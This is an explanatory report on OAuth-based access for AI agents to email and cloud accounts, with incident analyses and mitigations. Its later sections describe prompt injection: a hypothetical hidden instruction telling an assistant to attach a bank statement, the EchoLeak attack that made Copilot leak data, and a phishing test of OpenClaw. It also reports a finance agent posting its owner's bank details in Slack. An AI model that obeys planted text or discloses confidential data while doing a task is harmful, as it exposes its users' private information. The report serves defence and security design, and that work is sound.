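# Access control and containment for AI agents with delegated access to email and cloud accounts

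## How software gets access to a mailbox or cloud account

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools on a user's behalf. People and firms now let agents read their mail, send messages and change files in cloud storage. Agents get access through permission systems that providers such as Google and Microsoft first built for ordinary third-party apps, like calendar tools and backup services. Access control means the rules and mechanisms that determine which software may reach which account and what it may do there. Containment means limiting the harm when a thief obtains that access or the agent uses it badly.

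Google and Microsoft both provide this access through OAuth, an open standard that lets users give an application access to their account without sharing their password. Before OAuth, an app that wanted someone's mail asked for their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this approach. The app had to store the password, typically in readable form, and could then do anything the user could, with no time limit. The user could not block one app without changing the password, which blocked all the others too, and a break-in at any one app exposed the whole account. OAuth replaces the password with a separate credential for each application, which the provider can restrict or revoke without affecting the others. The 2012 version is still in force. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a proposed replacement,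 was still a draft in October 2026.

Maria, a hypothetical employee at a 200-person firm that keeps its mail and files with Google, wants to connect an outside vendor's AI agent to her mailbox of 40,000 messages. The agent would read her mail, draft replies and save attachments to her cloud storage. The steps for connecting it would be much the same on Microsoft 365, though some of the terms differ.

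### The authorization-code flow

OAuth has four roles. Maria is the resource owner, the person who can grant access. The vendor's application is the OAuth client. Google fills the other two roles. Its authorization server signs Maria in and issues credentials, and its resource server, here Gmail, holds the messages and answers requests for them.

The vendor's developers first register the application with Google, usually long before Maria has heard of the product. They supply details such as a name, a logo and a redirection address, the page on the vendor's site to which Google will later send users back. Google issues a client ID and a client secret. The client ID identifies the application and is public, so Hardt forbids servers to accept it alone as proof of identity. The client secret works as the application's password. An app that runs on the user's phone or laptop cannot reliably keep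 this secret, as Google acknowledges, because anyone with a copy of the app can extract it. Maria's assistant runs on the vendor's servers, where the secret can stay hidden.

When Maria clicks "Connect", the vendor's site redirects her browser to Google with a request for an authorization code. The request includes the client ID, the redirection address, the scopes the application wants (named permissions, such as reading mail) and a random value called the state. Google returns the state with its reply, so the vendor can check that the reply belongs to the session Maria started and was not planted by someone else.

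Google now signs Maria in, by whatever method her account requires. She types her password only on Google's page. Google then shows her the consent screen. Microsoft says the key details on its own consent screen are the list of permissions and the information about the publisher. If Maria approves at least one permission, Google records a grant and tells the vendor which scopes she allowed. She may allow fewer than the vendor requested.

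The vendor receives the approval in two stages. Google first sends Maria's browser back to the redirection address with an authorization code attached. The code cannot open any mail. To get working credentials, the vendor's server must contact Google directly and present the code, the redirection address and the client secret. This second stage is needed because a browser can leak the code. For example, a script on the landing page can read the address that contains it. Someone who copies the code this way still lacks the client secret. Hardt also recommends that codes expire within ten minutes and requires that each code work only once. If anyone presents a code a second time, the server must refuse it and should, where possible, cancel the tokens it has already issued for that code. The same standard also defines the implicit flow, which skips the exchange and delivers the access token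 straight to the browser, which may expose it to other software on the device.

Google exchanges the code for an access token and, if the vendor asked for lasting access, a refresh token. The access token is a short-lived credential that the application attaches to every request; in the standard's sample response, it lasts 3,600 seconds. The refresh token lasts longer, and the application sends it to the authorization server, never to Gmail, to get new access tokens. With one-hour tokens, an assistant that works around the clock makes 24 such exchanges a day, and Maria doesn't need to be present for any of them. Microsoft's consent page lists this lasting access as permission to "Maintain access to data you have given it access to", and any delegated permission implicitly includes it.

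To fetch its first message, the assistant gets a list of message IDs from Gmail, picks one, and sends a request that names the mailbox and the message, with the access token in the header. Google's reference for this request allows `me` in place of the mailbox address, since the token already determines whose mailbox it is. Gmail checks the token and returns the message.

| Stage | What Maria sees | What the vendor holds | What Google holds or sees |
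|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Nothing | Client ID and client secret | The application's registered details |
| Consent | The application's name and the permissions it wants | Nothing new | Maria's sign-in and her decision |
| Authorization code | A page redirect | The code, for a few minutes | Which client and address the code belongs to |
| Token exchange | Nothing | Access token and refresh token | The grant, with its scopes |
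| First message | Nothing | The text of the message | Which client asked for which message |
| Refresh | Nothing | A new access token | The refresh token and the client secret |

The token exchange and everything after it bypass Maria's browser. She cannot tell whether the assistant has opened ten of her messages or all 40,000 unless Google or the vendor shows her. Google can tell, but it cannot track what happens to a message after delivering it. If the vendor rents its language model from another company, that company also receives the text of Maria's mail, and nothing in the OAuth exchange records this.

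### Bearer tokens and scopes

The access token in Maria's case is a bearer token. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, a companion standard with the same main title, define this as a token that anyone who has it can use in any way that any other holder can. The holder does not have to prove anything else, such as control of a cryptographic key. If someone copies the token from the vendor's server, Gmail will respond to requests made with the copy exactly as it responds to the assistant's, because nothing in the token distinguishes the two. This is why tokens must be sent only over encrypted connections, and why developers are advised not to put them in web addresses, which servers routinely write to their logs.

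Refresh tokens are somewhat harder to abuse. A client that has a secret must present it along with the refresh token, so a thief needs both. Hardt points out that after a break-in, the vendor can change its one client secret much faster than it can cancel every customer's refresh tokens. The secret adds little protection if anyone can extract it from an installed app, and it doesn't protect against stolen access tokens, which keep working until they expire or the provider cancels them.

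A token's scopes determine what it can do. The provider defines these scopes, and each additional one widens the token's access. Google's scopes for Gmail include `gmail.readonly` for viewing messages and settings, `gmail.send` for sending messages, and `gmail.compose` for managing drafts and sending messages. `gmail.modify` allows reading, composing and sending, and excludes only permanently deleting messages without first moving them to the trash.

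Maria's assistant is supposed to draft replies and leave the sending to her, but no Gmail scope permits drafting and forbids sending. Once she approves `gmail.compose`, only the vendor's own software can keep the assistant from sending its drafts. The scopes also restrict the kinds of action the assistant can take, but not which messages it can act on. Some apply only while the user is interacting with an add-on inside Gmail, so they don't suit an assistant that works in the background, and `gmail.readonly` gives access to every message in the mailbox, however old. Maria and her administrator do have narrower choices, which they make when granting access.

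### Acting for one user or for everyone

Maria's grant is a delegated permission, so the application acts as her and can do only what she may do herself. It also needs the right scope. Microsoft gives the example of `Files.Read.All`, which in its delegated form lets an application acting for a user read every file that user can open. For Maria, that includes files colleagues have shared with her directly or through a team, as well as her own, so the permission may be broader than it sounds to the person approving it.

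`Files.Read.All` also exists as an application permission, which lets software act in its own name with no user present. In this form, it covers any file in the organisation. Backup services and other background programs use application permissions. The flow is shorter because there is no browser, no consent screen for Maria and no authorization code. The application proves its identity to the authorization server and receives an access token. Microsoft lets only administrators consent to these permissions, because no employee can sensibly approve access to everybody's files. For Microsoft Graph, its main programming interface, Microsoft limits consent to two senior administrator roles.

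Google reaches a similar result by another route. A service account is an account that belongs to an application instead of a person, and the application signs its token requests with a private key. By itself a service account has no claim on anybody's mail. A super administrator can change that through domain-wide delegation, entering the application's client ID and a list of scopes in the firm's admin console. As Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation* explains, the application can then reach the data of all the firm's users without asking for their consent. (Administrators can also use the feature merely to spare employees a consent screen when they sign in to an approved app.)

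The word "delegation" can be confusing here. A request made through domain-wide delegation runs as a particular employee, as with a delegated permission, but the application chooses the employee. Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices* states that scopes restrict the types of data a service account can reach, but not which users it can impersonate. If the vendor of Maria's assistant persuaded her administrator to connect the whole firm at once, and her colleagues' mailboxes were the size of hers, a single credential would give access to eight million messages, compared with 40,000 under her own grant. Google advises administrators to avoid the feature whenever ordinary consent would be enough.

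### When the client is an agent

The flow so far is the same whether the client is Maria's assistant or a program that copies flight times into her calendar. But the calendar program's developers decided in advance which requests it sends and when, and a careful tester could list them. An agent's language model chooses the requests while the agent is running. If Maria asks the assistant to file the invoices from March, the model chooses what to search for, which messages to open, which attachments count as invoices and where to file each one. The same instruction next month, over different mail, may lead to a different series of actions.

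*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats this gap between the request and the eventual action as the central problem. It distinguishes authentication, which establishes which software is calling, from authorization, which establishes whether this action is allowed for this person and this task. An agent with a valid token may pass the first check and still lack authority for what it is about to do. Gmail's check of Maria's token is much coarser than a check of each action against her task. The bearer-token standard provides error codes for a malformed request, an invalid or expired token, and insufficient scope, but none for a request within scope that the user never wanted.

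Everyone had relied on the vendor's fixed code, a safeguard outside OAuth, to keep an application to a small, predictable part of what its grant allowed. An agent removes that safeguard, so a realistic assessment of what might happen has to cover everything the grant allows. Overly broad grants were already a risk before agents. A calendar tool with too broad a grant could also have read private mail, and Surapani and colleagues concede that the principles they invoke, such as granting the least privilege a task needs and checking every access, are well established.

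An agent may also delegate work. Maria's assistant might send a scanned contract to a text-recognition service, or start sub-agents, which are model-driven workers that each handle part of a task. Surapani and colleagues warn that sub-agents can bring separate memories and credentials, and that authority may shift as it passes from one agent to the next. OAuth gives Google little information about this delegation. If a sub-agent uses the assistant's access token, Gmail associates the request with the assistant's client ID, and the request need not indicate which component made it or on whose instruction.

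Agents increasingly connect to tools, including mail and file services, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for finding and calling tools. An MCP server offers a set of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. The agent's software gives these definitions to the model, carries out the structured calls the model produces, and returns the results, which the model uses to decide what to do next. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* documents an MCP server for Gmail. Its `get_message` tool returns the full message by default, but an optional argument limits the result to the subject and a snippet, or to basic metadata. The model's choice of argument can therefore affect how much of a message leaves the mailbox. The call carries a bearer access token in its header, as a plain Gmail request does, so MCP works on top of OAuth here rather than replacing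 it. The number of available tools has grown quickly, with an empirical study cited by Surapani and colleagues counting 177,436 in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

The model decides what to do by reading text, so anyone who writes that text can try to influence the decision. Prompt injection is text in a message, file or web page that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a stranger might send Maria an ordinary-looking enquiry that includes a line, perhaps in white letters on a white background, telling the assistant to find her latest bank statement and attach it to the reply. Maria's request and the stranger's message both reach the model as text, and the model may fail to keep the two apart. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a way round authorization, in which untrusted content gains the user's authority. It is a version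 of what security researchers call the confused deputy, an intermediary with legitimate powers that someone else tricks into using them. The attacker needs only Maria's address, not a password or token. Every OAuth check succeeds because the real client is using a valid token within its scopes. The message can also be old, since an assistant that searches the mailbox may find one that arrived years ago. The OAuth grant provides no defence against these attacks, so whether one succeeds depends on the model and the defences around it.

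### The mailbox as a route to other accounts

Maria's mail contains contracts, salaries and private correspondence, so its loss would be serious. Many other services also treat control of her mailbox as proof of identity. Someone who has forgotten a password enters an email address, receives a link or a code, and chooses a new password. Anyone who can read Maria's mail as it arrives can therefore request a reset at, say, the firm's travel agency or web host, open the message and take over the account. Some services have replaced passwords with a sign-in link emailed each time, so anyone who can read her mail can sign in to those without a reset.

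An intruder needs only read access to use a password reset link sent to Maria's mailbox, so `gmail.readonly` carries the full risk even though it sounds cautious. Other scopes help the intruder hide. With `gmail.modify`, the intruder can move the reset message to the trash before Maria notices it, and with `gmail.settings.basic`, which covers mail filters, they can create a filter that does the same to later warnings. A metadata-only scope would withhold the message body, including the link, but would still expose a code in the subject line.

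Access to Maria's mailbox does not always let an intruder reset her other passwords. A service that also requires a code from her phone or a physical security key will stop an intruder who has only her mail. If the firm uses single sign-on, where employees enter their work applications through one central login, those applications may have no separate passwords to reset. The accounts most at risk are those without either protection, often ones that an employee opened with a work address without the administrator's knowledge. Maria's old mailbox also helps an intruder find these accounts, because its 40,000 messages are likely to include years of welcome emails, receipts and renewal notices from the services where she has an account.

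## How access granted to apps and agents has been misused

Access like Maria's can go wrong in four ways. An attacker can deceive a user into approving access, steal tokens from a supplier the user already trusts, or plant text that misleads an agent. An agent can also make a damaging mistake with no attacker involved. Deception and token theft have each affected hundreds of organisations. The two cases of planted text below are researchers' demonstrations, and the case of an agent's mistake rests on one press report, so these cases are little evidence of how often either problem occurs.

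### Deceived consent

The authorization-code flow that Maria will use needs a browser on the device requesting access. OAuth also offers device code sign-in for equipment that has no convenient way to sign in, such as smart TVs and printers. The device shows a short code. The user opens the provider's page on a phone or laptop, enters the code and signs in, and the provider issues tokens to the device. Microsoft acknowledges that this design has a weakness, because nothing firmly ties the session that requests access to the place where the user signs in. If the code came from an attacker's session and the user signs in, the provider issues the tokens to the attacker.

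In February 2026 a criminal service called EvilTokens began selling a ready-made version of this deception on the messaging app Telegram. The security company Huntress, which monitors Microsoft 365 accounts for other firms, saw one case on 19 February and two more on 24 February. Between 2 and 19 March it counted 344 affected organisations in the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Germany. Nearly all the cases therefore fell within 18 days, although the widely repeated figure of over 340 organisations in five weeks is also correct. The count covers only what Huntress could observe, so the full number may be higher. The victims included 26 construction and trades businesses, 18 law firms and 15 non-profit or social-service organisations, and a 200-person firm like Maria's would have been an ordinary target.

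A typical victim received a message about a construction bid or a document awaiting signature. Its link led, often through several other sites, to a page with a code and a button that opened Microsoft's sign-in page. Huntress confirmed that the sign-in page was genuine, so checking its web address would not have revealed the attack. Microsoft also found pages that imitated a browser window. The victim entered the code, then a password and a second factor if Microsoft asked for them. Victims who were already signed in only had to enter the code and confirm. Device codes expire after 15 minutes, which had limited earlier campaigns that sent the code by email. The EvilTokens pages generated a new code when the victim arrived.

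The attacker obtained an access token and a refresh token. According to Huntress, the refresh token can last up to 90 days and keeps working after a password reset. For some victims, Huntress saw an automated script using this access at 11:00 and 20:00 each day.

With the tokens, the attackers could read mail and look up the structure of the victim's organisation. Microsoft says they concentrated on a subset of the accounts, so 344 is not the number of mailboxes whose contents were stolen. They selected people in financial, executive or administrative roles and searched the mail of those with financial authority for wire-transfer details, unpaid invoices and executives' correspondence. They also created inbox rules that redirected or hid messages. In some cases they registered a new device within ten minutes to keep access for longer, and in others they waited several hours before accessing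 the mail.

EvilTokens advertised AI tools for tailoring lures and for finding sensitive messages in a captured mailbox. Microsoft states that the attackers used generative AI to write emails suited to each victim's job. Huntress found no two identical lures in its initial analysis and inferred that the attackers had used automation or AI, but it did not observe them using the AI features of Railway, the cloud-hosting company whose servers they used. An intruder reading Maria's 40,000 messages by hand may miss the few about payments, but the advertised search tool could look for them the way her assistant looks for invoices.

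Huntress noticed the campaign on 2 March, when its analysts saw unusual sign-ins at dozens of organisations at once, all from a narrow block of Railway's internet addresses. Three addresses accounted for about 84 per cent of the events. A single firm might have seen only one successful sign-in from a reputable hosting company, but comparing sign-ins across customers revealed the pattern. Huntress makes this point itself, and it has a commercial interest in doing so because it sells this kind of monitoring.

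The usual defences missed the attack for different reasons:

- Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity beyond the password, did not help because the victim supplied that proof to Microsoft.
- Microsoft's risk scoring had no reason to distrust Railway's addresses, which had a clean record.
- Email filters saw messages that differed from one another, with links that passed through trusted services, among them the link-checking services of other security companies.

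Huntress responded by blocking sign-ins from Railway for eligible customers, after checking that none had shown legitimate activity from there in the previous 14 days. CyberScoop reported that the block covered 60,000 Microsoft tenants, the separate environments Microsoft keeps for each organisation. Some customers complained that they had received no notice or choice. By midday on 23 March Huntress had blocked 113 further attempts, but blocking one host works only while the attackers keep using it. Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* describes a second wave in 2026 from another host, BL Networks. The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (May 2026) warns of a similar criminal kit first seen in April.

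Turning off device code sign-in is a more durable remedy. Microsoft and the FBI both recommend blocking it wherever a firm doesn't need it. According to Huntress' *Railway. LSHIY. Different Auth Flows, but the Same Lesson We Keep Skipping*, few firms had done so, and access policies that "looked correct but weren't" were also to blame. An office with no shared screens or printers that depend on device code sign-in would lose nothing by blocking it, and the deception would then fail even if an employee believed the message.

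Huntress found the EvilTokens campaign through suspicious sign-in events, and concluded that the attack was visible in sign-in records even where other defences detected nothing. An article in The Hacker News, contributed by a commercial partner and promoting the security vendor Reco, claimed instead that the attackers never produced a sign-in event that looked like an intrusion. The article also attributed the attack's success to users who click through OAuth consent screens by habit, but EvilTokens victims approved a sign-in with a code. Habitual consent may be a real problem, especially as each new agent brings another screen to approve, though the article offers no measurements of it.

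In consent phishing, the victim approves an attacker's application on a consent screen. The FBI alert *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (1 September 2026) describes a campaign under way since late 2025 against prominent people, their families and their acquaintances. The attackers register an application with a legitimate provider, under a name that suggests file storage or identity verification, and give it extensive permissions. They then write to the target, posing as a government official, a journalist or another public figure, and may ask the target to review a draft article. In earlier campaigns, they posed as event organisers who needed to verify a guest's identity.

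The target signs in on the provider's real page and sees a real permission request. Clicking "Allow" lets the attackers' application read and send mail and open files. The attackers never receive the password, and multi-factor authentication doesn't stop them because the target has already completed it when the request appears. A victim who later becomes suspicious may change the password and assume that is enough, but the application keeps its access. The FBI says only the victim can end that access, through the account's security settings, though in a work account the provider can also end it, as Google did in the Drift case described below. The alert does not say how many victims there were or how any of them noticed. CyberScoop reports that officials did not describe the attackers' origins or objectives.

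Firms need different settings to stop consent phishing and device code phishing. Requiring an administrator to approve unfamiliar applications could stop the consent phishing the FBI describes, at least on work accounts. The same rule might do nothing against EvilTokens, which firms need to stop by blocking device code sign-in.

### Tokens stolen from a trusted supplier

Maria's mail could be stolen even if she examined every request, because the vendor of her assistant stores working tokens for her mailbox. In 2025 thieves stole such tokens from Drift, a website chatbot sold by the sales-software company Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where companies keep customer records and support correspondence, and some had also connected it to their email.

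The intrusion began well before anyone used the tokens. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, Salesloft said that the intruder had access to its account on GitHub, a code-storage service, between March and June 2025. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user, then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and obtained customers' OAuth tokens. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account. A supplier's servers need both the client secret and the refresh tokens, so a break-in there may expose both.

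Google's threat-intelligence group describes the theft in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). From 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, the attacker used Drift's tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Larsen and colleagues judge that collecting these credentials was the main purpose. Old support correspondence is useful to a thief because people paste passwords and keys into it, as they do into email.

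On 9 August the thieves also used tokens from a separate integration, Drift Email, to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. Only accounts specifically connected to Drift were exposed, and the thieves could not move from them to other accounts in the same firm. Limiting access to individual accounts confined the damage, whereas a stolen credential with domain-wide delegation could have opened every mailbox in the firm.

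Google's first notice, on 26 August, passed on Salesloft's view that the campaign did not affect customers without a Salesforce connection. Google corrected this two days later. It confirmed the theft of the Drift Email tokens and told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. An administrator whose firm used Drift only for email, and who had read only the first notice, would have had no reason to act.

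Cloudflare (2025), an internet-infrastructure company, published a detailed timeline of its own case. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, and the integration could read its support cases in Salesforce. The intruder used the integration's stolen credential to first log in on the evening of 12 August. Over the next two days, they listed the types of record, studied how Cloudflare organised its cases, counted accounts and users, and looked up Salesforce's limits on automated requests. Cloudflare believes that last step helped the intruder avoid detection.

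On 17 August, the intruder started a bulk export at 11:11:56 UTC and finished it three minutes and 22 seconds later. The intruder deleted the export job 24 seconds after that, but Cloudflare reconstructed what had happened from the surviving logs. The export contained customers' contact details and the subject lines and text of support cases, but no attachments. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens, credentials that let programs use its services, in that text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them.

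Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August from Salesloft and Salesforce, which had revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, three days after the export. By 25 August it had begun a wider investigation, and on 2 September it informed the affected customers. Its ordinary login defences, such as multi-factor authentication, did not apply because the intruder used an integration's credential, and no person logs in when one program connects to another. Cloudflare has since recommended that firms restrict the internet addresses from which an integration may connect and watch for large exports.

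Salesloft says it has replaced OAuth tokens and other secrets, improved its logging, shortened internal sessions and cut privileges to the minimum each function needs. Customers can rarely inspect a supplier's security measures, so their main influence over such a theft is choosing what to connect and how much each connection can read.

The number of victims in the Salesloft Drift breach has been stated with more certainty as it has been repeated. The article in The Hacker News describes a compromised connector that spread across more than 700 Salesforce tenants. That figure appears to come from Austin Larsen of Google, who referred to "over 700 potentially impacted organizations" in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. Cloudflare refers to hundreds. "Spread" is also misleading because it suggests that the intrusion passed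 from one customer to the next. According to Salesloft, the attacker took the tokens from Drift and used them to enter customers' systems directly.

Similar incidents followed in 2026 at companies closer to Maria's assistant. One began at Context.ai, an AI company, and reached Vercel, a web-hosting company, in April. Another involved Composio, which connects agents to other applications. Such a service is an attractive target because one agent may need access to mail, files, calendars and chat, and a thief who breaks into it may find tokens for all of them. The administrator of Maria's firm would therefore need to ask who stores the tokens, since it may be a company not named in the assistant's advertising.

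### An agent misled by what it reads

In June 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, demonstrated a working prompt injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot, using a flaw it named EchoLeak. Copilot, the assistant for Microsoft's office software, answers an employee's questions by retrieving material from that employee's mail, files and chats.

The researchers showed that an outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions meant for Copilot. The employee did not have to open it or click on anything. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material and follow the instructions. Copilot would then put some of that material in a web address. The employee's browser loaded the address automatically, which sent the material to the outsider's server.

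In this case, Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, and the outsider had no access of their own. Login defences had nothing to detect, because the right employee was signed in and using an approved product. Blocking unknown applications would not have prevented the problem either, because Copilot came from the same company as the mailbox. The researchers who found the flaw reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers and said no customers were affected.

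The second case concerns OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and connect to their accounts. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised*, covered a phishing test of the agent by the security company Varonis in June. The headline refers to this test, not an attack on real victims.

The article's summary line calls agents as naive as people, which suggests that hidden commands like those in EchoLeak are not the only danger. A phishing message can be a plausible request, such as a note from a supposed colleague who has lost a contract and needs another copy. A filter that looks for text addressed to an AI system would miss it. Staff training may not help either if Maria's assistant deals with the message before she sees it. The assistant has permission to send mail as well as draft it, so it could send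 the contract out after a single misjudgement.

Neither demonstration shows how often criminals succeed this way, because researchers choose the product, the message and the task, and can adjust all three until the attack works. EvilTokens and Drift, by contrast, had real victims. The demonstrated attacks have no known victims, but this is weak reassurance because an attack like EchoLeak would have looked to the employee like an ordinary answer from Copilot.

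### An agent's own mistake

In October 2026 Business Insider reported that a personal finance agent had posted its owner's bank details in a company Slack. The agent had access to the bank details and could post in Slack. No attacker had deceived the owner, stolen a token or planted an instruction.

Login checks cannot catch such a mistake, because the correct software is using access that its owner gave it. Each permission may also look reasonable on its own. A finance agent needs financial information, and its owner might connect Slack to receive reminders there. The article in The Hacker News calls such an overlap a "toxic combination". In its example, one employee separately approves a meeting summariser for mail and calendar, an assistant for the shared drive and a third tool for the customer database. The vendor has an interest in selling a product that maps these overlaps, but that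 does not make the point wrong. A bank can record that an agent read an account balance, and Slack can record that it posted a message, but neither record shows that the message disclosed what the agent learned from the account.

Maria's assistant could make the same kind of error within a single mailbox. When answering a supplier's question about an unpaid invoice, it might search her mail, find a message about the firm's bank balance, and quote it in the reply. Narrower scopes would not separate the supplier's messages from the confidential ones, since both are mail. If the assistant only drafts replies, Maria might catch the error before sending. If it sends them itself, she may learn of the error from the recipient, and revoking its access then would not recall the message.

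### Where each route could have been stopped

A firm or its providers can intervene at four points. At consent, they can decide which connections to allow and how much each can access. At the supplier, they can protect the tokens and repair the software. They can check or limit a particular export, message or post before it happens. They can also revoke existing access.

Revoking access helps most when the attacker needs time. EvilTokens customers could hold a refresh token for up to 90 days, so ending that access early could prevent much of the harm. Cloudflare's intruder spent more than four days exploring, then exported data in under four minutes, so the only opportunity to intervene was during the exploration. A mistaken post may do all its harm as soon as it appears.

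Different threats also require action controls in different places. A confirmation prompt inside Maria's assistant could catch the assistant's own errors, but a thief who has copied her token would use other software and never see the prompt. Stopping the thief requires a limit that the mail provider enforces.

| Route | Consent | Supplier | Action | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived consent: EvilTokens, consent phishing | Yes. Block device code sign-in and require approval for unfamiliar applications | No. The attacker does not need to breach a supplier | Partly. The provider could limit exports or new inbox rules | Partly. It ends continuing access but cannot recover mail already taken |
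| Stolen supplier tokens: Drift | Partly. Fewer and narrower connections leave less to steal | Yes. Better protection could have kept the tokens from the thief | Partly. The provider could restrict bulk exports and the addresses that may connect | Only if early. At Cloudflare it came three days after the export |
| Misled agent: EchoLeak, OpenClaw test | Partly. Narrower access exposes less material | Partly. Microsoft could repair EchoLeak, but plausible lies remain | Yes. A check could stop the agent from sending data to an outsider | Partly. It prevents a repeat after someone notices |
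| Agent's own mistake: finance agent | Partly. The owner could keep bank access and workplace chat apart | Partly. Testing might reveal some errors before release | Yes. The owner could review the post before it appears | No. The details are already in Slack |

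## Granting access: identity, permissions and consent

Maria asks her firm's administrator before she connects the assistant. The administrator has to decide whose identity the assistant will use, which permissions it will have, who may approve them, and who will store the tokens.

### Whose identity the agent uses

Maria could let the agent act as her by giving it her password or letting it operate a browser where she has already signed in. This works even with services that don't support OAuth. But the agent then lacks the separate credential that OAuth provides, and the mail provider's records attribute every action to Maria. If a contract disappears from her mailbox, she cannot show that the agent deleted it. An employee who deleted a contract herself could also blame the agent.

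An OAuth grant solves part of this problem, because the provider can link each request to the vendor's client ID. But an ordinary client ID does not show whether the client is an agent. Google has begun to change that, in an announcement that Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026) dates to 24 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that agents from outside vendors must use dedicated client IDs, so that administrators and users can tell them apart from conventional applications. Google's new MCP servers also reject clients not registered as agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*. On 1 February 2027, Google begins technically enforcing its wider rules on how agents connect.

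The label will help Maria's administrator find the agents in a long list of connected software, but it will be less useful for tracing an action to one of the vendor's sub-agents, because they may all share the assistant's client ID.

Workspace Studio, Google's no-code automation tool, is more precise. GAT Labs, a vendor of Workspace security software, reports that Studio creates a dedicated client ID with a limited subset of the owner's permissions. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) lists these identities alongside new controls for access and auditing. According to TheNote's summary of the announcement, actions appear under the automation's name by default, but administrators can choose to show the owner's instead. A message under the owner's name may look more natural to the colleague who receives it, but it also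 suggests that a person wrote it. These settings don't cover Maria's assistant because it comes from an outside vendor.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, part of the identity system behind Microsoft 365, gives agents their own type of identity. Microsoft describes an agent identity as a special service principal, which is the record that represents an application inside one organisation. The agent identity has no credentials of its own. A parent record called a blueprint holds the credentials, creates agent identities and requests tokens for them.

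If Maria's firm used Microsoft 365 and the vendor had built its assistant on Agent ID, the assistant could act for her through what Microsoft calls the on-behalf-of flow. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* sets out the steps:

1. Maria signs in to the vendor's application, which receives a token that identifies her and is valid only for the blueprint.
2. The application passes this token to the blueprint.
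3. The blueprint proves its own identity to Entra and names the agent identity it wants to use. Entra returns a second token.
4. The agent identity presents both tokens. Entra checks that Maria's token was meant for this blueprint and that the second token belongs to this agent, then issues a token for the mail service.

According to Microsoft, the final token carries both the agent's identity and Maria's delegated permissions. If a contract disappears, the firm can tell Maria's own actions from the agent's and see whose authority the agent was using. Microsoft recommends this flow for personal data such as email, partly because it produces a strong audit trail. However, the two identities don't show why the agent acted. They would be the same whether Maria requested a deletion or a stranger's hidden text prompted it.

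This arrangement also changes who gives consent. An agent identity gets an error if it tries to open a consent screen, so an administrator has to approve the permissions on the blueprint, and the agent identities inherit them. This spares employees repeated prompts and leaves the decision to someone who may understand it better. But Maria may never see the list of permissions, and one approval can extend to every agent later created from the blueprint. A firm would do well to keep its mail agents and its harmless room-booking agents on separate blueprints.

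Credential theft is a second reason to separate them, because someone who obtains a blueprint's credentials may affect all the agent identities under it (Compass Security, 2026). Microsoft advises developers not to use client secrets for blueprints in production. It prefers managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft's cloud stores securely and replaces automatically, so developers have no secret to leave in a configuration file.

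An agent can also act in its own name instead of acting for Maria. Microsoft calls this unattended access, and it relies on the application permissions described earlier. It suits work that belongs to no particular employee, such as sorting a shared invoices mailbox overnight. The records then show which agent acted but name no employee, so the firm has to make someone responsible for the agent in advance. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Primer: Use RBAC for Applications to Control App Use of the Mail.Send Permission* warns that `Mail.Send`, granted as an application permission, covers every mailbox in the organisation, including those of executives and finance staff. Administrators can restrict an application to chosen mailboxes with RBAC for Applications, a feature of Microsoft's mail service. Microsoft says that agents can generally request the same permissions as other applications, except for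 a set it considers high-risk and blocks for agents.

An agent can also have its own mailbox. Guardz's *The Anatomy of Entra Agent ID* describes an optional user account for agents that need one to use Exchange mailboxes or Teams. The account has no password and is paired with a single agent identity. Maria could forward supplier invoices to such an assistant and keep the rest of her 40,000 messages out of its reach, and suppliers would see from the address that they were not writing to her. However, she could not ask it about anything she had not forwarded. For an assistant that must search her whole mailbox, a separate identity acting on her behalf gives the firm the most useful record.

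In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre asked for comments on how firms should identify agents, authorise them, link them to the people who delegate access, and log their actions. The paper starts from existing standards such as OAuth and imposes no requirements.

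### Which mail permissions to grant

Google and Microsoft divide mailbox access differently. The table compares Gmail's main scopes with Microsoft's delegated permissions, most of which belong to Microsoft Graph.

| Access | Gmail | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Basic details only | `gmail.metadata`: headers and labels, no message text | `Mail.ReadBasic`: no message text, previews or attachments |
| Read | `gmail.readonly`: all messages and settings | `Mail.Read`: all messages |
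| Draft | `gmail.compose`: manages drafts and also sends | No draft-only permission. `Mail.ReadWrite` can create drafts and cannot send |
| Send | `gmail.send`: sends, cannot read | `Mail.Send`: sends, cannot read |
| Modify | `gmail.modify`: reads, drafts, sends and moves to trash | `Mail.ReadWrite`: reads, creates, changes and deletes, cannot send |
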